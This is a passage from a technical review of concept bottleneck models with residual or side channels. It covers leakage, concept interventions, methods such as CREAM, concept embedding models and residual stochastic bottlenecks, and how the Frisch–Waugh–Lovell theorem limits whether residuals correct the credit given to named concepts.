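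$$\big[w \cdot c' + r(\phi(x))\big] - \big[w \cdot c + r(\phi(x))\big] = w \cdot (c' - c)$$

and $r$ cancels out. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) confirms this on datasets where plain post-hoc bottlenecks had responded badly to corrections. Adding the residual improved accuracy slightly, but accuracy rose no faster as the corrections accumulated.

A residual can make it harder to remove a concept from a model. In one experiment, every training photo of a table also had a dog, and the test photos had no dogs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights. Over ten such scenarios, average accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.0% for the model with concepts only, and from 65.7% to 71.3% for the model with a residual, which could still carry information about the dog.

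The difference almost disappeared in a second experiment, where 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete. Average gains were 9.9 percentage points without the residual and 9.4 with it. Those models used the larger, task-specific vocabularies, which may have left less information for the residual to carry.

### A side channel that can be switched off

Havasi and colleagues built the side channel behind their completeness score out of yes/no variables, $z$, with 20 of them for the hospital warning scores and 100 for the birds. Their model also passes on its named concepts as yes/no values, so there are no continuous scores in which to hide extra detail. For each input, it draws 200 random samples of $c$ and $z$ according to their predicted probabilities and averages the predictions:

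$$p_{\text{on}}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{c,z \sim p(c,z \mid x)}\big[p(y \mid c, z)\big]$$

Turning the channel off takes some care. Setting every $z$ to zero would feed the rest of the model a particular claim about the input, and probably a false one. Instead, a small extra network $q$ learns which values of $z$ usually accompany each combination of concepts, and supplies those:

$$p_{\text{off}}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid c)}\big[p(y \mid c, z)\big]$$

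For a review with good service, $q$ would fill in the short wait that usually goes with it. The prediction then depends only on the named concepts, though it includes whatever they imply about the missing ones.

Havasi and colleagues trained the model on subsets of the concepts. With the channel on, the model was as accurate as a jointly trained bottleneck whose continuous scores leak, and with the channel off, it did as well as a bottleneck that never had one. They conclude that the channel holds the information that would otherwise leak through the concept scores. Moving that information into the channel at least lets a user decide whether to include it.

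Concept interventions still worked here, although Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel would absorb the label and make them useless. On the hospital data, correcting concepts worked as well as in a model trained on the full vocabulary. On the bird data, it was less effective when only one or two groups of concepts were corrected, but it soon caught up. This differs from the hybrid bottlenecks above, perhaps partly because the side channel here is small and binary.

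The model also predicts each concept from the input and the concepts before it, so it can represent that "fur" rarely goes with "scales". Even without the side channel, this raised the share of bird photographs with every concept correct from 68.0% to 81.4%. But training was slower with both additions, taking 309 seconds per pass through the hospital training set, compared with 24 seconds for a standard bottleneck.

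### Widening each concept

A concept embedding model adds no separate route. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replace the single score for each concept with a vector, typically of 16 numbers. The model computes two vectors for concept $i$ from the input, $\hat{c}_i^{+}$ for when the concept is present and $\hat{c}_i^{-}$ for when it is absent, and mixes them according to the predicted probability $\hat{p}_i$ that it is present:

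$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\hat{c}_i^{+} + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\,\hat{c}_i^{-}$$

A person corrects a concept by setting $\hat{p}_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the vectors. During training, each concept has a 25% chance of being corrected automatically in this way, so that the final layer learns to respond to corrections.

Both vectors depend on the input, so two reviews with good service can have different "good service" vectors. The difference can give the final layer information about how long each diner waited, even though waiting time isn't a named concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that the output in this design depends completely on concepts, unlike in a hybrid. All the information does pass through the concept vectors, but a vector called "service" can still contain information about other things.

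In one experiment, they trained both kinds of model on the bird data with a random quarter of the concepts, then used a simple linear classifier to predict the other three quarters from the bottleneck. The classifier was right 94.3% of the time for the embedding model and 91.8% for the hybrid. They take this as a sign of more interpretable representations, but it is equally a sign that vectors named after 28 concepts hold a good deal of information about 84 others.

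The gains in accuracy are largest when the vocabulary is clearly too small. One CelebA task has 256 classes but only six yes/no concepts, which allow 64 combinations. The embedding model was about 5% more accurate there than a network without concepts. It also responded well to corrections, and it tolerated a few wrong corrections better than bottlenecks that give each concept a single score. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the wrong vector carries useful information about the task, which would mean that a vector's name is a poor guide to its contents.

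### Dropping the pathway during training

A model has no reason to use its concepts if the residual is always available. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, remove it at random. In their model, CREAM, the whole side channel disappears from a training step with probability $p$:

$$\hat{y} = h\big(g(x),\; b \cdot r(x)\big), \qquad b = 0 \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } 1$$

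When $b$ is 0, the model has only the concepts to predict from, so it has to use them. A user can also set $b$ to 0 after training to get a prediction from concepts alone. CREAM also restricts the connections by having a designer specify which concepts may influence each other and which classes each concept may influence. The side channel supplies only one number per class.

The test of CREAM on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, used eight broad categories as concepts. "Tops", for example, doesn't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover. A classifier given the true concept values was right 60.0% of the time. CREAM reached 57.1% without its side channel and 92.4% with it, close to the 92.7% of an ordinary network.

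A standard bottleneck with no declared side channel reached 91.2% accuracy with the same eight concepts. The true concept values allow only 60.0%, so the rest must have come from leakage. Leakage therefore acts as a hidden residual pathway, and a declared pathway loses no accuracy by comparison.

The side channel seems to fill gaps in the concepts instead of duplicating them. Its outputs were nearly constant from picture to picture for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify fully. They varied a lot for shirts, T-shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts confuse with other classes.

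With a higher dropout rate $p$, accuracy rose more steeply as Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected concepts. Higher rates also reduced accuracy slightly when the vocabulary was complete, but with incomplete vocabularies CREAM matched the ordinary network even with $p$ close to 1. Dropout therefore encourages the model to use its concepts but does not limit how much it relies on the side channel when the channel is available. Correcting a concept also leaves the side channel unchanged, so a residual that has picked up the mistaken concept will continue to counteract the correction.

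### Keeping the residual separate from the concepts

A problem arises when the residual encodes the same information as the concepts. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues call this concept-residual overlap. In *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (2026), they add a penalty for it during training. Their 2023 paper compared three ways to reduce it.

Whitening transforms the concept scores and residual units together so that they are uncorrelated across each batch of examples. A decorrelation penalty instead adds the squared covariances between concept scores and residual units to the training loss, and does not penalize correlations among the concepts. Both methods act only on linear relationships. If the residual contained the square of a service score that is symmetric around zero, the square would be uncorrelated with the score, and neither method would detect the overlap.

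Mutual information covers any kind of dependence, because it is zero only when the two are independent:

$$I(C; R) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{CR} \,\|\, P_C \otimes P_R\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $P_{CR}$ is the joint distribution of concepts and residual, and $P_C \otimes P_R$ is what that distribution would be if the two were independent. The value is hard to compute directly, so Zabounidis and colleagues train a helper network $q$ to predict the residual from the concepts and penalise

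$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{CR}}\big[\log q(r \mid c)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{P_C}\mathbb{E}_{P_R}\big[\log q(r \mid c)\big]$$

The penalty measures how much better the helper network $q$ predicts a residual from the concepts of the same image than from those of a randomly chosen image. It is zero when the concepts don't help $q$ predict the residual. If $q$ is weak, the penalty would miss dependence that a stronger network could exploit.

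The final layers learn from the true concept values, as in independent training, so the only leakage left to study is overlap between the concepts and the residual.

The 2026 paper uses five datasets, including CelebA and the bird and knee x-ray datasets. Zabounidis and colleagues found that the residual overlapped substantially with the concepts in standard models. Reducing this overlap with the mutual-information penalty made the models depend more on their concepts and respond better to corrections, with no loss of accuracy.

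A residual that is independent of the named concepts can't fully carry a missing concept that correlates with one of them, as waiting time does with service. It can carry only the part of waiting time that service doesn't predict, and the rest has to go through the service score.

### Turning residual directions into named concepts

Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat the residual as temporary. They use CLIP, a model that matches images with phrases, to turn each concept on an initial list into a direction in its image representation. Then they add a few unnamed directions and train them to capture what the list leaves out.

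The next stage converts the unnamed directions into words, one at a time, until none are left. Each step removes one residual direction and adds a new direction to the named concepts, starting from the average of the existing named concepts plus some noise. Training then adjusts the new direction to improve accuracy, while an extra loss moves it closer to the nearest entries in a large bank of candidate nouns and adjectives.

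On CIFAR-100, the method added 15 concepts to the initial 372 and reached 67.9% accuracy, compared with the 66.8% that Shang and colleagues got from a hybrid post-hoc bottleneck. A linear classifier on CLIP's full representation reached 70.0%. Across six sets of images with labelled attributes, average accuracy rose from 58.1% with the initial list to 70.1% after concept discovery. The gain was smallest on the bird images, from 59.9% to 62.4%, and Shang and colleagues acknowledge that it remains difficult to build a candidate bank for such fine distinctions.

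Of these designs, only this one is meant to name the missing concepts, and the names need checking. One discovered concept, "nectar", helped to tell honeybees from dragonflies, but nectar is rarely visible in a photograph, so the direction may respond to flowers or bees instead. The extra loss rewards a direction for being near a word, which doesn't guarantee that the word describes what the direction detects. If the bank has no word for the missing concept, the method can only return a nearby word, much as the classifier trained on snowy dogs ended up with "mountain".

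### Letting a correction reach the residual

In designs with a separate residual, correcting a concept normally does not change the residual. Suppose a model misreads a review and scores the service and the wait as bad. If a person corrects the service score, the residual still indicates a long wait, which the model may have inferred from the same misreading. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which correcting a concept also updates the residual.

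For each input, their model predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept scores $z_c$ and the residual scores $z_r$:

$$\begin{bmatrix} z_c \\ z_r \end{bmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\begin{bmatrix} \mu_c \\ \mu_r \end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} \Sigma_{cc} & \Sigma_{cr} \\ \Sigma_{rc} & \Sigma_{rr} \end{bmatrix}\right)$$

The means $\mu$ are the model's best estimates, and the blocks of $\Sigma$ describe the uncertainty in them. The block $\Sigma_{rc}$ describes how errors in the concepts correlate with errors in the residual. The model draws samples from this distribution, converts every score to a probability and then to a random yes or no, and passes all the values to a linear layer that predicts the class.

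When a person corrects the concepts to $z_c^{\text{int}}$, the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution gives the new residual:

$$z_r \mid z_c^{\text{int}} \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\big(z_c^{\text{int}} - \mu_c\big),\;\; \Sigma_{rr} - \Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\Sigma_{cr}\Big)$$

Take one concept, service, and one residual unit that happens to track short waits. Suppose the model's best guesses are −1 for service and −0.5 for the residual, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.6. A person marks the service as good, which sets its score to, say, 2. (The method uses the 95th percentile of the concept's predicted probabilities for "yes" and the 5th for "no".) The residual's mean becomes

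$$-0.5 + 0.6 \times \big(2 - (-1)\big) = 1.3$$

and its variance falls from 1 to 0.64. At the mean, the probability of a short wait rises from 0.38 to 0.79, although nobody mentioned the wait. With a covariance of zero, it would have stayed at 0.38.

This is a sensible way to repair a misread input, since one mistake is evidence of another. It is less suitable for measuring how much the model relies on service, because that requires holding the wait fixed. An auditor who changed the service score in this model would measure the combined effect of service and the wait the model inferred from it.

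The training loss has several parts. A base loss covers errors on the concepts and on the task, plus a penalty that favours few direct dependencies between variables. Marcou and colleagues then add an intervention loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(h(c, \hat{r}_c),\; y\big)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + \lambda_{\text{int}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$$

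Here $c$ holds the true concept values, $\hat{r}_c$ is a residual drawn from the updated distribution, and $\ell$ is the prediction error. The model therefore has to predict well both before and after a full correction. In the experiments, $\lambda_{\text{int}}$ was 1.

Marcou and colleagues tested the design on two image datasets, using both full and reduced sets of concepts. For the birds, the reduced set kept 22 of the 112 concepts, which cover features such as bill shape and breast colour. For Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which contains photographs of 50 kinds of animal, it kept nine of 85: black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. The residual had 20 units. The table gives percentage accuracy before any correction, averaged over three training runs.

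| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 100.0 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 76.2 |
| Yes/no bottleneck | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Stochastic bottleneck, no residual | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Residual stochastic, no intervention loss | 70.9 | 64.4 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
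| Residual stochastic | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |

The residual makes little difference with full vocabularies, but with the cut-down ones it adds 19 percentage points on the birds and 23 on the animals over the same design without it. The animal result is good evidence that the residual carries omitted information, because 91.8% is far above the 76.2% that the nine true concepts allow.

The bird result is harder to interpret. With the true values of the 22 concepts, accuracy could reach 84.9%, but the stochastic bottleneck gets only 49.0%, so most of its errors come from mispredicting those concepts. Some of the residual's 19-point gain probably comes from correcting these errors. The model's lead over the ordinary network may also partly reflect how that network was built. Marcou and colleagues gave it a hidden layer of the same width as the bottleneck, only 42 units here, which may be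 why its accuracy drops from 68.6% to 64.8% on the same photographs.

Correcting all 22 concepts raised the residual model's accuracy on the birds above 90%. The true concepts alone give only 84.9%, so the model must have combined them with something in the residual. The concept embedding model was slightly more accurate once all the concepts were corrected, but the residual model was more accurate after only a few corrections, which matters because each correction takes an expert's time.

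The intervention loss mattered most when the residual was large. With 500 residual units and no intervention loss, accuracy hardly changed as Marcou and colleagues corrected more concepts. With the loss, the model responded to corrections about equally well whether it had 20 residual units or 500. This may also help explain why the hybrid bottlenecks from 2022, which had hundreds of extra units and no such loss, were unresponsive to corrections.

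It's less clear how much the conditioning formula contributes. The experiments vary the loss and the size of the residual, but none keeps the loss while removing the covariance. Marcou and colleagues note that the mechanism can fail. A model's means could predict good service and short waits for the same reviews, while the model treats its errors on the two as uncorrelated. $\Sigma_{rc}$ would then be close to zero, and correcting the service concept would barely change the residual.

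Unlike Zabounidis and colleagues, Marcou and colleagues want the residual to depend on the concepts, though not to duplicate them. If the residual were independent of the concepts for each input, conditioning would do nothing. The dependence makes a prediction easier to correct, but it also makes it harder to tell which pathway a piece of information took.

### Accuracy after corrections

The next table collects the results on concept interventions. The rows come from different experiments, so only the two with 22 bird concepts are directly comparable.

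| Design | Test | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid bottleneck | Birds, CelebA | Similar to an ordinary network | Little change |
| Hybrid post-hoc bottleneck | Several datasets | Slightly above concepts only | Rises no faster than with concepts only |
| Latent side channel | Hospital records, birds | Similar to a leaky bottleneck | Similar to a model trained on all concepts |
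| Concept embedding model | Birds, 22 concepts | 64.8% | Above 90% |
| CREAM | CelebA, smiling or not, 7 concepts | 80.9% | About 84.5% |
| Residual stochastic bottleneck | Birds, 22 concepts | 68.2% | Above 90% |

Nearly all of these tests use images. The exception is the hospital records, which consist of 13 measurements per time step. None of the tests use text, so the figures above may not apply to language models such as Steerling-8B, which now have residual pathways too.

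The bird and animal figures probably overstate the benefit of concept interventions in particular. Every image of a species has the same concept labels, so correcting a concept gives the model a fact about the species, even if the photograph doesn't show it. The correct labels for 22 concepts are enough on their own to identify most species. Restaurant labels are much less informative. In CEBaB, two reviews with the same labels for food, service, ambiance and noise can still get quite different star ratings from BERT, so correcting all four concepts would leave much more of the prediction to the residual.

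## Does adding a residual correct the credit given to named concepts?

Adding a residual can make a surrogate fit its predictor perfectly without correcting the weight on any named concept. Take the restaurant predictor again. Its score is 0.5 × service + 1.0 × waiting time, the two concepts correlate at 0.6, and a surrogate that has only service gives it a weight of 1.1. That surrogate explains 65% of the variance in the score. Now add a residual that can carry anything else in the review, provided that it doesn't correlate with service. The surrogate becomes

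$$f = 1.1 \times \text{service} + 1.0 \times (\text{waiting time} - 0.6 \times \text{service})$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives the predictor's formula, so the surrogate now explains all the variance, but its weight on service is still 1.1 instead of 0.5.

That weight is the change in the score when service improves by one standard deviation and the residual stays fixed. But the residual stays fixed only if the wait also improves by 0.6, so 0.6 of the change is due to waiting time.

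The same formula could describe a bottleneck model with a residual pathway, trained on diners' ratings. In that model, a concept intervention and a counterfactual edit give different results. Raising the service score by 1 inside the model doesn't change the residual, so the output rises by 1.1. Rewriting the review to improve the service changes both, because the model computes both from the text. The service score rises by 1 and the residual falls by 0.6, so the output rises by 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5.

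### The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem

The weight stays at 1.1 because of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. According to this theorem, a variable's coefficient in a multiple regression equals its coefficient in a simpler regression that uses only the part of that variable that the other variables can't predict (*A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023).

The proof takes a few lines. Let $c$ be service and $r$ the residual. Least squares gives

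$$f = b_0 + b\,c + d\,r + e$$

where the error $e$ is uncorrelated with both $c$ and $r$. Let $\tilde{c}$ be what remains of $c$ after subtracting its best linear prediction from $r$. Taking the covariance of both sides with $\tilde{c}$ gives

$$\text{Cov}(f, \tilde{c}) = b\,\text{Cov}(c, \tilde{c}) + d\,\text{Cov}(r, \tilde{c}) + \text{Cov}(e, \tilde{c})$$

The last two terms are zero, and $\text{Cov}(c, \tilde{c})$ equals $\text{Var}(\tilde{c})$, so

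$$b = \frac{\text{Cov}(f, \tilde{c})}{\text{Var}(\tilde{c})}$$

If the residual is uncorrelated with service, it can't predict service. Then $\tilde{c}$ is just $c$ with its mean subtracted, and $b$ is the weight service would get without a residual, which is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 in the example. If the residual were waiting time itself, $\tilde{c}$ would be service − 0.6 × waiting time. The covariance would be 0.32 and the variance 0.64, which gives the correct weight of 0.5. With more named concepts, a residual that is uncorrelated with all of them likewise leaves their weights unchanged.

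*The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) notes that statisticians have known the result since 1907 and that it follows from linear algebra alone, with no assumptions about where the data came from. It therefore still holds with more reviews or a larger residual network.

If the last layer is linear, the theorem applies directly to models trained to keep the residual separate from the concepts, such as those of Zabounidis and colleagues. This separation stops the residual from duplicating the service score, but it also keeps the weight on service at 1.1.

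Fitting the residual after freezing the concept weights, as in the hybrid post-hoc bottleneck, leads to the same model, because the part of the score left to fit is

$$f - 1.1 \times \text{service} = \text{waiting time} - 0.6 \times \text{service}$$

### When the residual trains jointly with the concept weights

Suppose instead that the residual is unconstrained and trains at the same time as the weight on service. It could then settle on waiting time plus any multiple of service, because the weight on service can make up the difference:

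$$f = (0.5 - a) \times \text{service} + 1.0 \times (\text{waiting time} + a \times \text{service})$$

The formula holds for every value of $a$.

| $a$ | Residual | Weight on service |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | Waiting time − 0.6 × service | 1.1 |
| 0 | Waiting time | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Waiting time + 0.5 × service | 0.0 |
| 0.8 | Waiting time + 0.8 × service | −0.3 |

All four models give the same score to every possible review, so no test of their predictions can distinguish them. In statistical terms, the weight is not identified. Training will still produce a number for it, but that number depends on things like the starting values and the regularisation, and is not reliable evidence about the predictor.

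Statisticians who add a neural network to an ordinary regression have the same problem. *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) pointed out that an unconstrained network can learn linear effects of any features it shares with the regression, which makes it impossible to attribute those effects to one part or the other. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, ran simulations with true weights spread evenly between −2.5 and 2.5. When the two parts trained together without constraints, the typical error in the weights was above 1.5 in most cases, about as large as the weights themselves. In an example from *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024), the network captured almost all of the linear part.

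The errors aren't always that large. When Rügamer fitted such a model to about 120 million US flight records to explain delays, most of the estimated effects needed only a small correction afterwards, but those of scheduled departure and arrival times needed a larger one. An analyst couldn't have known which effects to trust without making the correction.

The correction is called post-hoc orthogonalisation. It takes the trained model, finds everything in the network's output that the named features could have predicted linearly, and moves it into their weights. Predictions don't change. In the restaurant example, regressing the residual on service gives a slope of $0.6 + a$, so the corrected weight is

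$$(0.5 - a) + (0.6 + a) = 1.1$$

The unknown $a$ cancels, so everyone who applies the correction gets the same weight, which is the weight from a regression on service alone. The method suits Rügamer's purpose of collecting the whole linear effect of a feature in one place, but it can't separate the effect of service from that of an omitted concept that correlates with it.

Projecting the residual during training would give the same answer, but it causes a problem when batches are small. Rügamer shows that if a training batch has fewer examples than there are named features, the projection removes the network's contribution entirely. With the 112 bird concepts and batches of 64 photographs, for example, the residual would contribute nothing during training.

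Dropping the residual at random, as CREAM does with its side channel, also gives service a weight of 1.1 in this example. When the residual is present, it can make up for any weight on service, so those training steps don't favour one weight over another. When it is absent, the model has to predict from service alone, for which the best weight is 1.1. This holds for any dropout rate above zero, assuming squared error, a linear concept part and a residual flexible enough to fit the rest.

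In Marcou and colleagues' design, correcting a concept also shifts the residual, so even a correct weight wouldn't be enough to give a concept the right credit. If training found the correct weight of 0.5 for the service score, with waiting time as the residual, an auditor who raised that score by 1 could still see the output rise by 1.1. The extra increase would also vary between reviews, because the learned covariances between concepts and residual differ from one input to the next.

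### Does MCCE correct the weights?

Gao and Chen designed the Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer (MCCE) for vocabularies with missing concepts. It computes extra variables, called pseudo-concepts, from each review and makes them orthogonal to the named concepts. A linear model then estimates the predictor's output from both. The pseudo-concepts act as a residual, and the orthogonality is meant to ensure that they add information the named concepts lack.

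The table gives the average Euclidean error for BERT on the human-edited reviews in CEBaB.

| Method | One concept omitted | Two concepts omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain surrogate (S-Learner) | 1.10 | 1.29 |
| MCCE | 0.99 | 1.02 |

MCCE has the lower error in both cases, and its advantage grows when a second concept is missing. By the theorem, however, adding orthogonal variables shouldn't change the weights on the named concepts. Gao and Chen's definition of an estimated effect explains why MCCE still has the lower error. The derivation below uses their equations, but they don't report its result.

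Let $x$ be the original review and $x'$ the edited one, with concept values $c$ and $c'$. Let $z$ be the pseudo-concepts, which stay at their original values, and let $s$ be the surrogate. The estimated effect, which for both methods subtracts the predictor's own output for the original review, splits into two parts:

$$s(c', z) - f(x) = \underbrace{\big[s(c', z) - s(c, z)\big]}_{\text{set by the concept weights}} - \underbrace{\big[f(x) - s(c, z)\big]}_{\text{misfit on the original review}}$$

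In a linear surrogate, $z$ cancels out of the first bracket, which leaves the concept weights multiplied by the change in the concepts. If the pseudo-concepts are uncorrelated with the named concepts, adding them doesn't change those weights and can improve only the second bracket, the misfit.

For the restaurant predictor, an edit that improves service by one standard deviation has a true effect of 0.5. The plain surrogate estimates the effect as 1.1 minus its misfit on that review. The misfit averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the mean squared error is (1.1 − 0.5)² + 0.8² = 1.00. A perfect pseudo-concept removes the misfit, so the estimate is 1.1 for every review and the squared error is 0.36. The root-mean-square error falls from 1.0 to 0.6 even though the weight on service hasn't changed.

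For their S-Learner, Abraham and colleagues defined the estimate as the difference between two surrogate outputs. The misfit doesn't enter this calculation, so the gain disappears and both versions of the surrogate would estimate 1.1. Scoring MCCE this way on CEBaB would be a simple test of whether its weights are any better.

The derivation assumes that both surrogates are linear and that the pseudo-concepts are uncorrelated with the named concepts across reviews. In the real comparison, however, the plain surrogate is a logistic regression, whose weights can change when an uncorrelated variable is added. Gao and Chen also write their orthogonal projection for a single input, which doesn't guarantee zero correlation across a dataset. MCCE's weights may therefore differ from the plain surrogate's, but nothing in the method moves them closer to the predictor's true reliance.

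The results in the table fit the derivation. Hiding a second concept makes the plain surrogate fit worse, and pseudo-concepts can largely correct for this. That may be why the plain surrogate's error rises by 0.19 and MCCE's by only 0.03. If so, the results also suggest that the second omission caused little extra misattribution in this dataset.

These figures can't be compared directly with the error of 0.74 that Abraham and colleagues found for a surrogate with all four concepts, because the two papers' results aren't on the same scale. The baseline that substitutes a different review with the same labels has an error of 0.81 in Abraham and colleagues' paper and 1.52 in Gao and Chen's.

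### Removing confounding with the task labels

Bahadori and Heckerman tried to remove bias from the concepts themselves. They found that 112 of the 312 attributes in the bird dataset were easier to predict from the photograph than from the species. The ten with the largest difference all concern colour, and they suspected that lighting and background influence both the image and the annotator's judgement.

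Their causal graph starts with the correct label $y$, here the species. The species determines the true concepts $d$, and these help to produce the image $x$. A hidden factor $u$ affects both the image and the recorded concept labels $c$:

$$c = d + h(u)$$

There is also a direct arrow from the species to the image, for information that the vocabulary misses. The important assumption is that $u$ is independent of $y$. If a green reflection is equally likely for every species, the species can serve as an instrumental variable, something that is related to the concepts but unrelated to the hidden factor. The procedure has three steps:

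1. Predict each recorded concept from the label. For birds, this means replacing each annotation with the species average, which removes the influence of the individual photograph.
2. Train a network to predict these cleaned-up concepts from the image.
3. Predict the label from the network's concept predictions.

An analyst can then fit an unrestricted network to whatever the concepts fail to explain, much like the residual in a post-hoc bottleneck.

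One photograph shows why this can help. An annotator marked a pelagic cormorant as definitely having a green back and a green upper tail, probably because of reflections. The species averages for these labels are 0.12 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the new method predicted 0.11 and 0.16. In several other images, the annotators couldn't see the relevant colours, and the method filled in plausible values.

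In simulations, the new method's estimated concepts correlated more strongly with the true ones than the ordinary procedure's did. As the data grew, recovery became perfect only when the hidden factor and the label affected separate directions in the data. On the bird photographs, the correct species was among the model's top five guesses 49.3% of the time, up from 39.5%. Bahadori and Heckerman also deleted the concepts that each method ranked as least important and retrained. Accuracy relative to its starting point stayed higher with the new rankings.

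The gain in accuracy isn't strong evidence for the explanations. A species' 312 averages nearly identify it, so a network trained to predict them is partly learning to predict the species directly.

More seriously, the independence assumption rules out the kind of omitted concept that causes misattribution. Lighting may have nothing to do with the species, but waiting time does affect the rating. To see what happens, suppose the label is the diner's rating, with the same formula and correlation as before, and both concepts are normally distributed. The best prediction of service from the rating is

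$$\mathbb{E}[\text{service} \mid y] = \frac{1.1}{1.85}\,y \approx 0.59\,y$$

where 1.1 is the covariance of service with the rating and 1.85 is the rating's variance. The "debiased" service concept is therefore a scaled-down copy of the rating. A network that predicts it from the review will learn

$$0.30 \times \text{service} + 0.59 \times \text{waiting time}$$

A concept named "service" now depends twice as much on the wait as on the service, and it predicts the rating perfectly. With several concepts and many classes, the distortion would be less extreme but in the same direction. The method is reasonable for cleaning up noisy annotations but unsuitable when an omitted concept affects the output.

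### What could identify the right weight?

The data and the predictor's outputs can't determine the weight on service if the residual can contain any amount of service. Determining that weight requires defining what the residual means independently of the fit.

One option is to measure the omitted concept and include it in the regression, but a noisy measurement helps less than an exact one. Suppose an analyst has only an estimate of waiting time that has a correlation of 0.8 with the real wait and errors unrelated to anything else. Including it reduces the weight on service from 1.1 to 0.78, so nearly half of the misattribution remains. A second estimate with unrelated errors would allow an exact correction, because the analyst could work out how noisy each estimate is from how closely the two agree.

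These corrections depend on hard-to-check assumptions about the errors. *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (2021) notes that researchers have provably correct methods for noisy stand-ins for a hidden variable only in a few simple cases, under strong assumptions. It was largely unclear whether methods that infer the hidden variable with neural networks find the right answer even with unlimited data.

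More recent work tries to state conditions under which a residual does correct the credit given to named concepts. *Identifiable Estimation of Causal Concept Effects under Visual Latent Confounding* presents UnCoVAEr, a model that learns to represent unlabelled factors from images, using the observed concepts and outcomes as a guide. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the learned factors are sufficient to correct the estimated effects, and it reports lower bias than earlier methods on handwritten digits and celebrity photographs. An auditor would still have to decide whether those assumptions hold for a restaurant review or a language model's output.

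Counterfactual edits need fewer assumptions. In all four models in the table of residuals, rewriting a review to improve service by one standard deviation changes the output by 0.5. The edit changes both the service score and whatever part of the residual depends on service, so the value of $a$ doesn't matter. An analyst could build a better surrogate by estimating the concept weights from edits and freezing them before fitting the residual. With the service weight frozen at 0.5, the residual has to be waiting time itself.

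In CEBaB, 99% of workers' edits received the majority label the worker was aiming for, but it's harder to confirm that nothing else changed. Workers often rewrote a large part of the text, and the labels cover only four concepts, so they can't show whether an edit to the description of service also changed the implied wait.

If neither measurements nor edits are available, the analyst can ask how strong an omitted concept would have to be to change the conclusion. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) develops a general theory of bounds on the bias from omitted variables. The theory covers many kinds of effect and flexible machine-learning models, and it requires only a judgement about the most that omitted variables could explain. Lin and colleagues adapted it to text.

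A surrogate for a deterministic predictor is an especially simple case, because there is no random noise in the outputs. Anything the surrogate fails to explain must come from something it leaves out. Let $u$ stand for everything the predictor uses besides the service term, on a standard scale, and let $\rho$ be its correlation with service. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the surrogate's errors, the size of the misattribution is

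$$|\gamma\delta| = \tau \times \frac{|\rho|}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}$$

The analyst can calculate $\tau$, which is 0.8 in the example, and has to judge only how large $\rho$ could be.

| Largest plausible correlation | Possible range for the true weight |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 to 1.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 to 1.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.03 to 2.17 |
| 0.9 | −0.55 to 2.75 |

The analyst can be confident that the predictor rewards good service unless the omitted concepts correlate with service at about 0.81 or more. The correlations among the named concepts give a rough idea of whether a correlation that high is realistic.

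Completeness scores are useful here because a vocabulary that closely reproduces the predictor's outputs has a small $\tau$. An omitted concept then needs a higher correlation with a named concept to distort that concept's weight by the same amount. In the earlier case of a predictor that ignores service, the surrogate explained 90% of the variance and gave service a weight of 0.95. The omitted concept's correlation of 0.95 with service was enough to account for that entire weight, but a lower correlation would not have been.

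The calculation has to use the surrogate's errors without the residual. With a perfect residual, $\tau$ is zero and the formula gives no misattribution, even though the weight on service may still be 1.1. The same requirement applies to the bounds of Lin and colleagues, which adjust for the parts of a text outside the concept of interest. A residual equal to waiting time − 0.6 × service partly consists of that concept. With this residual, fidelity would be perfect and overlap would not be a problem, so the estimate would look completely robust even though it was wrong by more than a factor of two.

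## How much do predictions depend on the residual, and does that spoil the explanation?

A list of concept weights can look the same whether the residual adds a little detail or determines nearly every prediction. To tell these cases apart, Debot and Marra run a model twice, once normally and once with a residual that carries no information about the input, and count how often the prediction stays the same.

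### The Sidechannel Independence Score

Let $c$ stand for the concepts and $z$ for the residual. In normal use, or default mode, the model computes

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\,p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid c, z)$$

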